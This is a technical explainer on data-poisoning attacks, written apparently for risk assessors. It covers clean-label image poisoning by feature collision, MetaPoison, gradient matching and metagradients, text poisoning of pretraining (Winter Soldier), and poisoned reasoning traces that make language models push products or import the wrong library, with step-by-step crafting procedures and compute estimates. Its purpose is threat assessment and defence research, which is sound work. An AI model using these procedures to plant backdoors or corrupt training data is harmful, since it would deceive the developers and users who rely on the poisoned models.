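1. Choose a few existing samples as carriers, such as organic chemistry problems.
2. Collect questions on the target topic, such as online privacy, and have a public reasoning model answer them in the way the attacker wants, for instance by recommending a particular product.
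3. Combine each of the resulting traces with a carrier's trace, either by joining them end to end or by asking a language model to merge them smoothly.

None of these steps uses gradients or requires access to any model's weights. For 10 poisons, the attacker needs 10 generated answers and, with the smoother method, 10 merges.

Chaudhari and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 samples, 10 of them poisoned. When the poisoned samples and the target topic were both in chemistry, the model recommended a fictional textbook in 79% of its answers to questions about study materials. When chemistry problems carried an advertisement for a privacy product, the advertisement appeared in 69% of answers about privacy. Teaching the model a false idea succeeded less often, at 43% within chemistry and 22% across topics. The highest success rate, 98%, was for code that imports the wrong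 software library, with 200 poisoned samples among 20,000 programming samples.

These results show that a behaviour can spread from one kind of question to another, but the poisoned traces do contain text about the target topic, including the recommendation itself. When the attacker joins two traces end to end, the second is openly about a different question. The victim learns to imitate these traces, so the attacker has still inserted the wanted output, in a part of the sample that a check of questions and final answers doesn't cover. The attack fits the rule about unconstrained insertion better than its "clean-label" description suggests.

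Reading the traces misses many poisoned samples. Chaudhari and colleagues asked a strong language model to rate each trace's consistency. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 14% of clean samples, the model caught 41% of the joined traces but only 18% of the merged ones when the carrier and target topics were related.

Other attacks keep the behaviour out of the text entirely. Indirect poisoning of language models does this using gradients from a proxy model. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's unrelated outputs, requires the two models to be closely related.

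### A decision procedure

An assessor can settle whether an attack needs gradients by working through these questions.

1. What would a training sample look like if it openly demonstrated the behaviour? If the attacker could get such samples into the data, assume that no gradients are needed and go on to how many it would take. For a backdoor, the sample includes the trigger.

2. If they could not get in, what stops them? It might be a labeller, a human reader, an automated filter or a rule about subject matter. Check that this safeguard covers everything the model learns from, including reasoning traces and captions. If part of the sample goes unchecked, the attacker can put the behaviour there and again needs no gradients.

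3. If the safeguard covers the whole sample, could the attacker satisfy it by choosing unusual but genuine samples, or by having a language model write plausible ones? This may require queries to a model, though not its weights. The poisons may be weaker, so the attacker may need more of them.

4. If that would not work either, the attacker probably needs gradients, and the remaining question is which ones. To disguise an image from human readers, gradients from a public encoder may be enough. An attacker who has to influence the victim's training without showing it the behaviour needs the gradients of a training loss, computed on a proxy model that resembles the victim closely enough for the poisons to transfer.

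## How poisons are crafted with gradients from a proxy model

An attacker who crafts poisons has to work out what a model will learn from them before the victim has trained it. The poisons affect the attacker's goal only through a training run, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. Geiping and colleagues write it out for an attacker who alters some of N training images, adding a change Δᵢ to image xᵢ, so that the trained model gives a target image x_t the wrong label y_adv:

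min_Δ ℓ(f(x_t; θ\*(Δ)), y_adv)

where θ\*(Δ) = argmin_θ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

θ is the model's weights, and Δᵢ is zero for every image the attacker does not control. A limit on the size of each Δᵢ keeps the changes inconspicuous. The first line is the outer problem, in which the attacker looks for the changes that minimize the adversarial loss, which is the loss on the target with the wrong label. The second line is the inner problem, which is ordinary training.

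Other goals change only the outer problem. In an untargeted attack, the attacker maximises the loss on clean held-out samples. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) also considers an attacker who wants particular mistakes, such as 8s classified as 3s. That attacker labels some held-out 8s as 3s and minimises the loss on them.

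To improve a poison x step by step, the attacker needs the gradient of the outer loss A with respect to x. By the chain rule, this is

∇ₓA = (∂θ\*/∂x)ᵀ ∇_θA

The first factor is the rate at which every trained weight would change as the poison changes, and it depends on the whole training run. Computing the second factor takes one backward pass through a trained model. Crafting methods differ mainly in how they use a proxy model to estimate the first factor or avoid needing it.

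### An exact answer for convex models

Models such as logistic regression have a convex training loss: it forms a single valley, with no other low points where training could stop. At the bottom of the valley, the gradient of the training loss L is zero. If the attacker moves the poison slightly, the bottom moves too, and the gradient must be zero at the new place as well. Differentiating the condition ∇_θL = 0 with respect to x gives

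∂²L/∂θ∂x + H · ∂θ\*/∂x = 0, and so ∂θ\*/∂x = −H⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂θ∂x

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂x describes how the gradient of the poison's loss with respect to the weights changes as the poison's features change. The same change in gradient moves the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat and hardly at all where it curves sharply.

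Researchers call the result the implicit gradient. Biggio and colleagues used it in their 2012 attack on support vector machines, and later attacks on other convex models used it too. The attacker has to train the proxy to an exact minimum of its training loss, because the condition fails anywhere else, and then invert the Hessian H. For a proxy with p weights, H has p² entries and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. With a million weights, H would have a trillion entries. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a method that needs less computation. It solves one linear system using products of H with vectors, without computing H in full, but it still requires an exact minimum.

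Developers don't train deep networks that precisely, and the loss of a deep network has many local minima. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that extending the implicit gradient to such models means giving up any guarantee that it is correct.

### Differentiating through the training run

Each step of gradient descent computes new weights from the old ones and the data, so the final weights are an explicit function of the poison. The attacker can differentiate this function even if training doesn't reach a minimum.

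Suppose the proxy trains for T steps of size η, with θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇_θL(θ_t). The attacker starts at the end of the run, setting a to ∇_θA at the final weights and b to zero. The attacker then goes back through the steps one at a time, making two updates at each:

b ← b − η (∂²L/∂θ∂x)ᵀ a

a ← a − η H a

Both derivatives are evaluated at θ_t. At every stage, a is the sensitivity of the attacker's goal to the weights at that point in training, and b is the running total of the poison's effects on the steps covered so far. When the calculation reaches the first step of training, b equals the gradient ∇ₓA.

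This calculation needs the weights from every step, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead recover the earlier weights by undoing the steps one at a time, adding back the change each one made. The recovered weights are only approximate, because the procedure computes each change at the later weights, whereas the original run computed it at the earlier ones.

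They tested the attack on spam filters with 100 training emails, using 80 to 200 training steps for each gradient. With 15% of the data poisoned, the error rates of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network with ten hidden units rose to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisons that made up less than 6% of the data almost doubled a linear classifier's error rate. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) write in *MetaPoison* that the attack does not work on deep networks.

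### Feature collision

The problem is much easier when the victim downloads a trained network and retrains only its last layer, because the poisons cannot change the layers below. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) exploited this in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* with a method called feature collision, which Cinà and colleagues describe as a heuristic that avoids the two-level problem.

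The frozen layers turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), which had 2,048 numbers in the main experiment. The attacker takes a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly assign to the target x_t, and looks for the poison

p = argmin_x ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term gives the poison nearly the same features as the target. The second keeps it close to the base image, so that a human labeller gives it the base image's label. β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker alternates between a gradient step that brings the poison's features closer to the target's and a step that pulls its pixels back towards the base image. When the victim trains the last layer, the model learns to put the poison in the base class. Because the target has almost the same features, the model puts it in the base class too.

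Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a classifier that tells dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They attacked 1,099 targets one at a time, using a single poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. An earlier attack by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, which approximated the implicit gradient, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. As Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge, the perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had more weights than there were training images, so it could fit any poison exactly.

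The attacker needs the victim's own frozen layers as the proxy, or a close substitute. An attacker who doesn't know which network the victim downloaded can look for a poison whose features are close to the target's in several networks at once. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) normalises the distance in each network so that no single network dominates the total distance.

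Feature collision works much less well when the victim trains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues compared networks trained with and without a poison and found that the boundary between the two classes hardly moved. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of its labelled class, while the target's features stayed where they were. They raised the success rate to as much as 60% by using about 50 poisons and blending the target image into each of them, at 30% opacity according to Huang and colleagues. The blending puts a visible part of the target into the training data, which makes the attack more like inserting the target with the wrong label.

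### A few training steps on many proxies

MetaPoison returns to the two-level problem, but Huang and colleagues differentiate through only two steps of training:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇_θL(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇_θL(θ₁)

x ← x − β∇ₓ ℓ(f(x_t; θ₂), y_adv)

The training loss L includes the poisons, so the gradient in the last line measures how changing the poisons now would affect the adversarial loss two steps later.

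Two steps only roughly approximate a full training run, which would have about 100,000 in this setting. Huang and colleagues argue that two are enough because earlier theoretical work shows that the first few steps capture most of the gradient under mild conditions, while numerical errors build up with each further step. They also argue that an exact gradient for one run would be of limited use, because the victim will start from different random weights and see the images in a different order. Poisons that they crafted on a single proxy overfitted to that network at that stage of its training and did not work on newly initialised networks.

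They therefore use 24 proxies, each at a different stage of training, and repeat the following round 60 times:

1. Copy each proxy's weights, take two look-ahead steps on data that includes the poisons, and record the adversarial loss.
2. Average the 24 losses and move the poisons a step down the gradient of that average. Trim any change that exceeds the limits.
3. Train each proxy for one more epoch (a pass through the training data) without the poisons. Restart any proxy that has finished its training from new random weights.

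By the last round, Huang and colleagues have adjusted the poisons to networks at every stage of training and from many starting points. To do the same, an attacker needs a good guess at the victim's architecture, training data like the victim's, and enough compute to train 24 proxies at once.

### Gradient matching

Looking ahead by a single step leads to a much cheaper method. Let g_p be the gradient of the poisons' loss with respect to the weights and g_t the gradient of the adversarial loss. If the proxy takes a small step of size α down g_p, its adversarial loss changes by approximately

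−α (g_t · g_p)

For gradients of a given size, the fall in adversarial loss is greatest when the two point in the same direction.

Inserting the target with the wrong label would add g_t directly to the victim's training. For attackers who can't do that, Geiping and colleagues make poisons whose gradient imitates g_t. A full imitation would have to match the gradient's size as well as its direction, but the size varies greatly over a training run. The attack therefore matches only the direction, by minimising

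B(Δ) = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t = ∇_θ ℓ(f(x_t; θ), y_adv) and g_p = Σᵢ ∇_θ ℓ(f(xᵢ + Δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with the sum covering only the poisons

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attack has six steps:

1. Take one proxy that someone has already trained on clean data, and keep its weights fixed.
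2. Choose training images that already have the label y_adv.
3. Give each image a random change within the allowed limit.
4. Randomly shift, crop and flip the images, compute B, and differentiate it with respect to the pixels.
5. Adjust the pixels to lower B and trim any change that exceeds the limit. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 250 adjustments.
6. Repeat from step 3 with new random changes, for eight attempts in all, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest B.

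Because B is made of gradients with respect to the weights, step 4 takes the gradient of a gradient. This step uses only the poisons and the target, so the attacker doesn't need the rest of the victim's training data, and a public pretrained network can serve as the proxy. Geiping and colleagues could therefore poison ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, without training their own ImageNet model to craft the poisons.

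### A worked example in logistic regression

In logistic regression, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. The model computes a score w·x for an input x and turns it into a probability, σ(w·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), that the label is 1. For a sample with label y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

∇_w ℓ = (σ(w·x) − y) x

The gradient is a multiple of the input. If the poison and the target both have label 1, both multipliers are negative, so the cosine between their gradients equals the cosine between their inputs. Matching the gradients therefore means rotating the poison's input towards the target's.

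In a small example, the proxy has weights w = (1, −1) and the target is x_t = (1, 3). The target's score is −2, so the proxy gives it a 12% probability of label 1, the label the attacker wants. The attacker has a base sample b = (3, 1), correctly labeled 1, and may change each feature by up to 0.5. The best choice is (2.5, 1.5), because no other allowed point is closer in direction to the target.

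The table compares what happens if the proxy takes one training step, of size 1, on a single sample with label 1.

| Training sample | Multiplier | Cosine with target's gradient | Target's probability of label 1 after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base sample (3, 1) | −0.12 | 0.60 | 22% |
| Poison (2.5, 1.5) | −0.27 | 0.76 | 47% |
| Target itself (1, 3) | −0.88 | 1.00 | 99.9% |

For the poison, the step adds 0.27 × (2.5, 1.5) to the weights, which become (1.67, −0.60). The target's score rises from −2 to −0.12, just below 0, where the proxy's prediction would change. A real attack would also have to overcome the clean samples with label 0, some of which would pull the score back down.

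The better angle accounts for only part of the improvement. The rest comes from the poison's multiplier, which is more than twice the base sample's. Moving the poison towards the target also lowered the probability the proxy assigns to the poison's label, and samples with a lower label probability change the weights more. The cosine objective doesn't measure gradient size. Geiping and colleagues found that on small, thin networks, attacks work better when they match the gradient's size too.

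The labels matter as much as the inputs. If the poison had label 0, its multiplier would be positive, and the attacker would have to turn the poison away from the target. This is why, in step 2 of the algorithm, the attacker picks images that already have the desired label.

### What changes in a deep network

In the example, the cosine depends only on the two inputs, so the poison stays aligned with the target even if the proxy's weights are very different from the victim model's. In a deep network, the alignment also depends on the weights.

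For a single sample, the gradient in a fully connected layer is the product of two lists of numbers. One is the list of activations a that enter the layer, and the other is the error signal e that comes back to the layer from the output. For one poison and one target, the cosine between their gradients in that layer is

cos(e_p, e_t) × cos(a_p, a_t)

In logistic regression, a is the input, and e is the single number σ(w·x) − y. In the last layer of a deep network, a is the list of features, so matching gradients there is close to causing a feature collision. In the layers between input and output, both a and e depend on the network's weights.

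This dependence helps the attacker disguise the poisons. A small change to the pixels can greatly change the activations and error signals deeper in the network, so a poison can imitate the target's gradient without looking like the target, whereas in the logistic example it had to move visibly in the target's direction. The poisoned ImageNet photographs that Geiping and colleagues display are hard to tell from the originals. The objective B also covers every layer, including the early ones that adapted and undid feature collisions.

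The disadvantage is that the attacker aligns the poison's gradient with the target's at only one set of weights, those of the finished proxy. The two gradients may not align in the victim model, whose weights pass through many other values during training.

### The descent proposition and its strongest assumption

Geiping and colleagues prove a proposition about what alignment can achieve. Let g be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss at some step, and γ the angle between g and the adversarial gradient g_t. Assume that the adversarial loss has a lower bound and that its gradient changes no faster than a constant M times the distance moved. If the victim's step size α satisfies

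αM < β cos γ · ‖g_t‖ / ‖g‖

for some fixed β below 1, the step lowers the adversarial loss as well as the training loss. The published statement of the proposition has the fraction upside down, but the proof has it this way up. If, in addition, cos γ stays above some fixed positive number from some point onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero.

If the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions, training steps that lower the victim's loss on one also lower it on the other. Geiping and colleagues say the strongest assumption is that the gradients are almost always aligned. The attacker has arranged this alignment at only one set of weights.

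The proposition has two other gaps. It concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, which comes mostly from clean samples, whereas B includes only the poisons. And a gradient of zero doesn't imply a low loss, so training could settle at a point where the target keeps its correct label. The proposition explains how the attack can work, but an assessor can't use it to predict whether a given attack will succeed.

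Measurements partly support the assumption. Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With poisons in the data, the average cosine between the training gradient and the adversarial gradient stayed positive throughout training. Without them, it started positive and then turned negative, so ordinary training was moving the model away from the attacker's goal.

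They also compared crafting methods on victim models trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Crafting method | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 42.5% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.25% |

Each figure comes from ten randomly chosen cases, with standard errors of up to 13 percentage points. The comparison may also favour gradient matching, because MetaPoison was tuned for smaller pixel changes combined with colour shifts. But the gaps on ResNet-18 are large, and several of the same researchers worked on both attacks.

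Poisons crafted without the random crops and flips in step 4 succeeded every time against victims who trained on unmodified images, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who cropped and flipped theirs. Including random crops and flips in the crafting raised success against the second group to 91%.

### Metagradients

Gradient matching is fast because it doesn't follow the training run. In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues instead computed exact gradients through the whole run. These gradients, which they call metagradients, measure how a trained model's performance changes with choices made before training, such as the pixels of the training images.

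The REPLAY algorithm goes backwards through training, as the 2017 attack does. It stores the state of the run at a few points and recovers the states in between by retraining from the nearest earlier one, rather than by undoing steps. It divides the run into segments, and those into smaller segments, which keeps the number of stored states proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. The attacker must fix every random choice in the proxy's training so that each rerun is identical.

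With ordinary training procedures, the resulting gradients were often infinite and generally useless. This fits Huang and colleagues' warning about differentiating through many steps. Engstrom and colleagues found that the outcome of ordinary training varies erratically as the data change, so a gradient at one point poorly predicts the outcome for slightly different data.

They solved this by changing how the proxy trains. They tried modifications such as wider networks, different placement of the normalisation layers and smaller final outputs. For each, they trained three times on data shifted progressively in one direction and checked whether the weights kept moving consistently, a property they call metasmoothness. The smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ordinary ones.

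Engstrom and colleagues used this for an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, replacing 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%). The victim model's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, which is lower than the 83% a single-layer network reaches when trained on the clean data.

The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, finds a set of weights that performs badly, then searches for poisons that make those weights a minimum of the training loss. Under the same conditions, it reduced accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Its designers had reported a larger drop. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison be a valid image, with pixel values in the normal range.

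Engstrom and colleagues retrained the victim from new random weights, with the images in a new order, each time they measured its accuracy, so the damage didn't depend on the attacker predicting those details. But the victim used the attacker's smoothed training procedure. When they put the same poisons into an ordinary training run, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attack did less damage than it had with the smoothed procedure, but still far more than Gradient Cancelling.

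This attacker knows the victim's training set and learning algorithm, and may choose the poisons' labels as well as their pixels. The poisons don't have to resemble natural images, so the result is weak evidence of what a clean-label attacker could do.

### Carrying gradient matching to text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary with no small steps between them, so there is no gradient with respect to the text. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) gets around this problem in an attack on language model pretraining.

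The poisoner here is a dataset's owner who wants to find out later whether someone has trained a model on it. She tries to make any such model learn to give a particular response to a particular prompt, both made of random tokens. This secret pair never appears in the data. She knows the victim's tokenizer and architecture, but not the weights, and she can see which tokens the finished model assigns the highest probabilities. Someone with worse intentions could use the same method to plant a harmful behaviour.

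The owner crafts a poison x_p on a proxy that she has pretrained, by maximising

cos(∇_θ log p(y_s | x_s), ∇_θ log p(x_p))

where x_s is the secret prompt and y_s the secret response. This is the same objective as for images. To make it differentiable, she replaces the token at each position of the poison with a list of probabilities, one for each of the 49,136 tokens in the vocabulary. A language model first turns each token into an embedding. The proxy skips this stage and receives an average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities.

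The average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the owner can compute gradients and use them to improve the probabilities step by step. A technique called Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise to make each average resemble a draw of a single token. At the end, she draws an actual token for each position.

Bouaziz and colleagues give three different poison counts for each secret: 64 poisons of 256 tokens in the general description, 32 of 512 tokens in the main comparison and 128 of 64 tokens in an appendix. In the main comparison, they scattered copies of the poisons through the data until the poisons made up 0.003% of it. In a run of 5 billion tokens, that would be 150,000 tokens, or about 290 samples of 512 tokens.

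They measure success with a p-value, the probability that a model which had never seen the poisons would rank the secret response at least as highly. Gradient matching reached a p-value of 10⁻¹⁴ on a victim model with 360 million parameters and four secrets, each with a one-token response. A simpler method, which put pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response into random text, reached 10⁻⁴ at best. Gradient matching reached 10⁻⁵⁵ on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and five-token responses. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) published the final version at the International Conference on Learning Representations with the same main result.

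These p-values are very strong evidence that the poisons had an effect, but they are not attack success rates. An unpoisoned model has a 20 in 49,136 chance of ranking a given random token among its 20 most likely. The chance that it does so for all four secrets is (20/49,136)⁴, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A p-value this small therefore requires only that the secret tokens rank in the top 20, which is enough for the owner's test but not for an attacker who needs the model to produce a particular output.

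Inserting the secrets directly into the training data still worked best, but Bouaziz and colleagues prefer the indirect method because a developer can stop a model from repeating its training text word for word. Gradient matching hides the behaviour, but the poisons are detectable because they are strings of unrelated tokens. A standard text-quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality.

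### Influence functions

Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, go back to the implicit gradient and approximate it for neural networks. Their tool is the influence function, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one of its training samples were different. For a small change δ to sample x in a training set of n, the estimated change in the weights is

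Δθ ≈ −(1/n) (Ĥ + λI)⁻¹ · (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x) · δ

This formula differs from the one for convex models in two ways. It replaces the Hessian with Ĥ, an approximation that treats each layer separately, and it adds a small number λ along the diagonal of Ĥ to ensure that Ĥ has an inverse. The attacker picks a quantity to increase, such as the log-probability of the wrong label, and looks for the δ within the allowed limit that increases it most.

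The calculation is closely related to gradient matching. If the inverse matrix were replaced by a constant, the attacker would maximise the inner product of the poison's gradient and the target's. Infusion adds an estimate of how far the weights will move in each direction. The attacker also uses influence scores to choose which samples to alter. Rosser and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access to the proxy model and a representative sample of the training data.

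On CIFAR-10, Rosser and colleagues altered 100 of 45,000 images for each attack. The probability of the attacker's label rose in all 2,000 attacks, and the share in which it was the model's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because they tried all ten labels for each of 200 images, so one attack in ten aimed at the answer the model already gave. If all of those answers stayed the same, about 30% of the remaining attacks changed the model's answer.

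In these tests, the victim model resumed from the proxy's own weights after nine epochs and trained for only one more epoch on the altered data, so it had little opportunity to unlearn the poisons. The effect shrank when Rosser and colleagues trained for longer.

Results on language models were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues pretrained a model with 8 million parameters on simple children's stories, then tried to make it predict one animal's name in place of another's. They changed about 10% of the tokens in each of 100 documents. The substitute name usually became more likely, but it overtook the correct one at only about 0.1% of the relevant positions. In experiments with a simple cipher, the attack mostly strengthened tendencies the model already had. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the method reliably changes behaviour only in image models, and that there is no good evidence that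 the attacks would survive full pretraining or later training.

One possible reason is that the estimates are poor for language models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence scores, which are supposed to predict how removing or reweighting training samples affects a model. While fine-tuning four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used the scores to find the samples that should most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Removing these samples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

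Replacing the samples' answers with explicit refusals had a much larger effect, which also exceeded the effect of making the same replacement in randomly chosen samples. Luo and colleagues were not designing an attack, but their result suggests that influence scores may be more useful for choosing which samples should explicitly demonstrate a behavior than for computing subtle changes that avoid demonstrating it.

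## Estimating the compute the attacker needs

An attacker who crafts poisons pays to obtain proxy models, to optimise the poisons on them, and to train trial models that show whether the poisons work:

total cost = K · C_proxy + R · S · K · c_step + V · C_trial

K is the number of proxies and C_proxy is the compute needed to obtain one. S is the number of optimisation steps, R is the number of restarts (attempts that begin from new random changes) and c_step is the compute needed for one step on one proxy. V is the number of trial runs and C_trial is the compute needed for each.

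The attacker may need compute to train a proxy model, optimise the poisons and do trial runs, but any of the three amounts can be zero. An attacker who writes poisons by hand needs no proxy and no optimisation, and downloading a proxy takes almost no compute. The attacker can reuse a proxy against many targets but has to repeat the optimisation for each. Trial runs are optional, although an attacker who skips them won't know whether the attack works.

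For image models, a convenient unit of compute is the pass, which means running one image forward through the network and propagating the gradient back. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch takes 50,000 passes.

### What one optimisation step processes

The biggest differences in compute between crafting methods come from c_step. A step of gradient matching processes only the P poisons. The proxy's weights and the target stay fixed, so the attacker computes the target's gradient only once. A step of MetaPoison, which simulates a short stretch of training, processes all N images in the training set.

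Measured in epochs, and before any allowance for second derivatives, optimisation by gradient matching costs

(P/N) · S · R · K

With one proxy, 250 steps and 8 restarts, that is 2,000 times the poisoned share of the data. An attacker with a small poison budget therefore needs little compute, even if the dataset is huge. The compute MetaPoison needs doesn't depend on the budget in this way, because it has to run the clean images through the network whether there are 50 poisons or 5,000. Huang and colleagues so crafted 5,000 poisons together and used subsets of them to test smaller budgets.

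### MetaPoison's two price tags

Huang and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison takes 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison. They multiply 2 look-ahead steps by 2 for differentiating through them, by 60 rounds and by 24 proxies. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the same attack takes 8,893 epochs of training.

According to a footnote in the MetaPoison paper, each look-ahead "step" is one epoch, a run through the full dataset in small batches. Every image, clean or poisoned, makes 5,760 passes, so the attack takes 5,760 epochs, or 288 million passes on CIFAR-10.

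The higher count also includes work the lower one omits. Between rounds, each proxy trains for another epoch on clean data. Geiping and colleagues treat this as a third step, which gives 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs. They then add the epochs needed to bring the 24 proxies to their different starting points, 0 + 1 + … + 23. They give this sum as 253, but it is 276, so the total should be 8,916.

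The estimate also seems to contain a larger error in the other direction, because it doubles the clean epoch. The factor of 2 accounts for differentiating through the look-ahead steps, which the clean epoch doesn't require. Counting that epoch only once gives 5,760 + 1,440 + 276 = 7,476 epochs. On either count, the attack takes about as much compute as training the victim model 40 times, at the 200 epochs Huang and colleagues used for each victim.

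The reported time for crafting 500 poisons is about 6 GPU-hours, or 2.4 to 2.9 seconds per epoch, which is fast but plausible for a six-layer network and images 32 pixels wide. Loading saved proxies cuts the total by a sixth, to 5 GPU-hours. Preparing the proxies accounts for under 4% of the epochs, so epoch counts are only a rough guide to running time.

The choice of unit also affects Huang and colleagues' comparison of MetaPoison with feature collision. Feature collision takes 12,000 passes per poison and passes only the poison itself through the network, so 500 poisons need 6 million passes, about a fiftieth of MetaPoison's 288 million. Huang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two methods need about the same compute once the proxies are trained.

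### Gradient matching in the same units

An attacker who uses gradient matching to craft 500 poisons, with 250 steps and 8 restarts, makes 500 × 250 × 8 = 1 million passes, or 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each step takes the gradient of a gradient, which Engstrom and colleagues estimate needs two to three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. The attack therefore needs about as much compute as 40 to 60 epochs, less than 1% of what MetaPoison needs.

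Geiping and colleagues describe their time budget as "on the order of one epoch". This is about right for their ImageNet experiments, where they poisoned 0.05% or 0.1% of the images. The formula gives one or two epochs for those fractions, before adding the allowance for second derivatives. One epoch is too low for their CIFAR-10 experiments, where they poisoned 1% of the images.

Witches' Brew reports that crafting the poisons for ImageNet takes under 4 GPU-hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. It estimates that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days on the same hardware, a figure extrapolated from the epoch count because nobody ran that attack at this scale. The ratio between the two times, about 3,000, is of the same order as the ratio between the two methods' epochs, so the saving comes mainly from leaving the clean images out of each step.

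The 4 GPU-hours cover crafting the poisons on a single downloaded proxy model. Extra proxies improved the attack modestly but consistently in the paper's smaller experiments, and each one increases the compute needed for both the proxies and the optimisation.

Huang and colleagues suggested that the computing power needed for MetaPoison would give researchers time to design defences before such attacks became a dominant threat. Gradient matching removed most of that computing requirement within the same year. An assessor who rules out an attack because it needs too much compute is assuming that nobody will find a more efficient method.

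### Paying to find out whether the poisons work

An attacker can't tell from the optimisation loss when to stop. In one MetaPoison experiment, the average adversarial loss on the proxies levelled off after about 25 rounds, but the poisons went on becoming more effective for as many as 200. Huang and colleagues found this by saving the poisons at intervals and training 20 new victim models on each saved version.

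An attacker can learn whether the poisons work only by training models on them. For gradient matching, this testing may take more compute than crafting the poisons. Geiping and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 victim model for 40 epochs, so a single trial run takes about as much compute as making the poisons. They did eight runs for each set of poisons, for a total of 320 epochs.

Even eight runs give an imprecise estimate of the attack's success rate. If all eight fail, the true rate could still be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. An attacker who would accept a one-in-three chance may decide that more testing isn't worth the money.

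### What crafting costs now

The GPU-hours above are from 2020, and the hardware is older still. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (2025) gives times in seconds for an attack on deep hashing, in which a network turns each picture into a short code so that a search engine can find similar pictures. The attacker trains a proxy on a tenth of the victim's data, about 13,000 images, in around 80 seconds, then makes 100 poisons by gradient matching in about another 60 seconds. These times show that compute is no obstacle to an attack of this size. They don't measure how much faster hardware has become, because the task is different and there are fewer poisons.

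Metagradients, the exact gradients through a whole training run, take much more compute. Engstrom and colleagues' method runs the training procedure 1 + log_k(T) times for each metagradient, where T is the number of training steps. The attacker chooses k, which trades computation against storage, since the method keeps about k · log_k(T) copies of the training state.

Their CIFAR-10 victim trains for 12 epochs in batches of 250, or about 1,900 steps. One metagradient takes about 12 training runs and 22 stored states with k = 2, or 3 runs and about 90 states with k = 44. The backward sweep adds the equivalent of one or two more runs. At the larger k, a single metagradient therefore takes as much compute as 50 to 60 epochs of training, which is about as much as a complete gradient-matching attack on the same dataset.

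An attacker needs many metagradient steps. Engstrom and colleagues took 50 when they used the method to tune a learning-rate schedule, and a poisoning attack with the same number would take 2,500 to 3,000 epochs. The steps have to run one after another, so an attacker can't finish sooner by running them in parallel on more machines. As with MetaPoison, using fewer poisons doesn't reduce the compute per step.

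Storage was the tighter limit for earlier methods. According to the same paper, recording every operation to differentiate through it would take terabytes even for a toy model trained on handwritten digits. With the new algorithm, Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models of up to 2 billion parameters, but their language-model work used them to choose useful training data for fine-tuning. In an attack on pretraining, each metagradient would take as much compute as several pretraining runs.

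### Searching for text poisons by trial and error

An attacker who poisons fine-tuning data can use all the available compute for trial runs. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidate poisons that openly demonstrate a backdoor, and search for the set that works best. They fine-tune a model on a few randomly chosen sets and measure the success of each. They then train a small language model to predict a set's success from its text, and use it to rank millions of other sets. They run real trials on only the most promising sets, and use the results to improve the next round of predictions.

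This search needs no gradients from the victim model or a proxy of it, but it does need a model to fine-tune and clean data to mix with the poisons. The quality of its results therefore depends on how closely the attacker's set-up matches the victim's.

With the model, the clean data and the number of poisons held fixed, success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisons were included. Testing every combination is infeasible because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 poisons from 900, but Muhamed and colleagues need only a few hundred trial runs to train their predictor.

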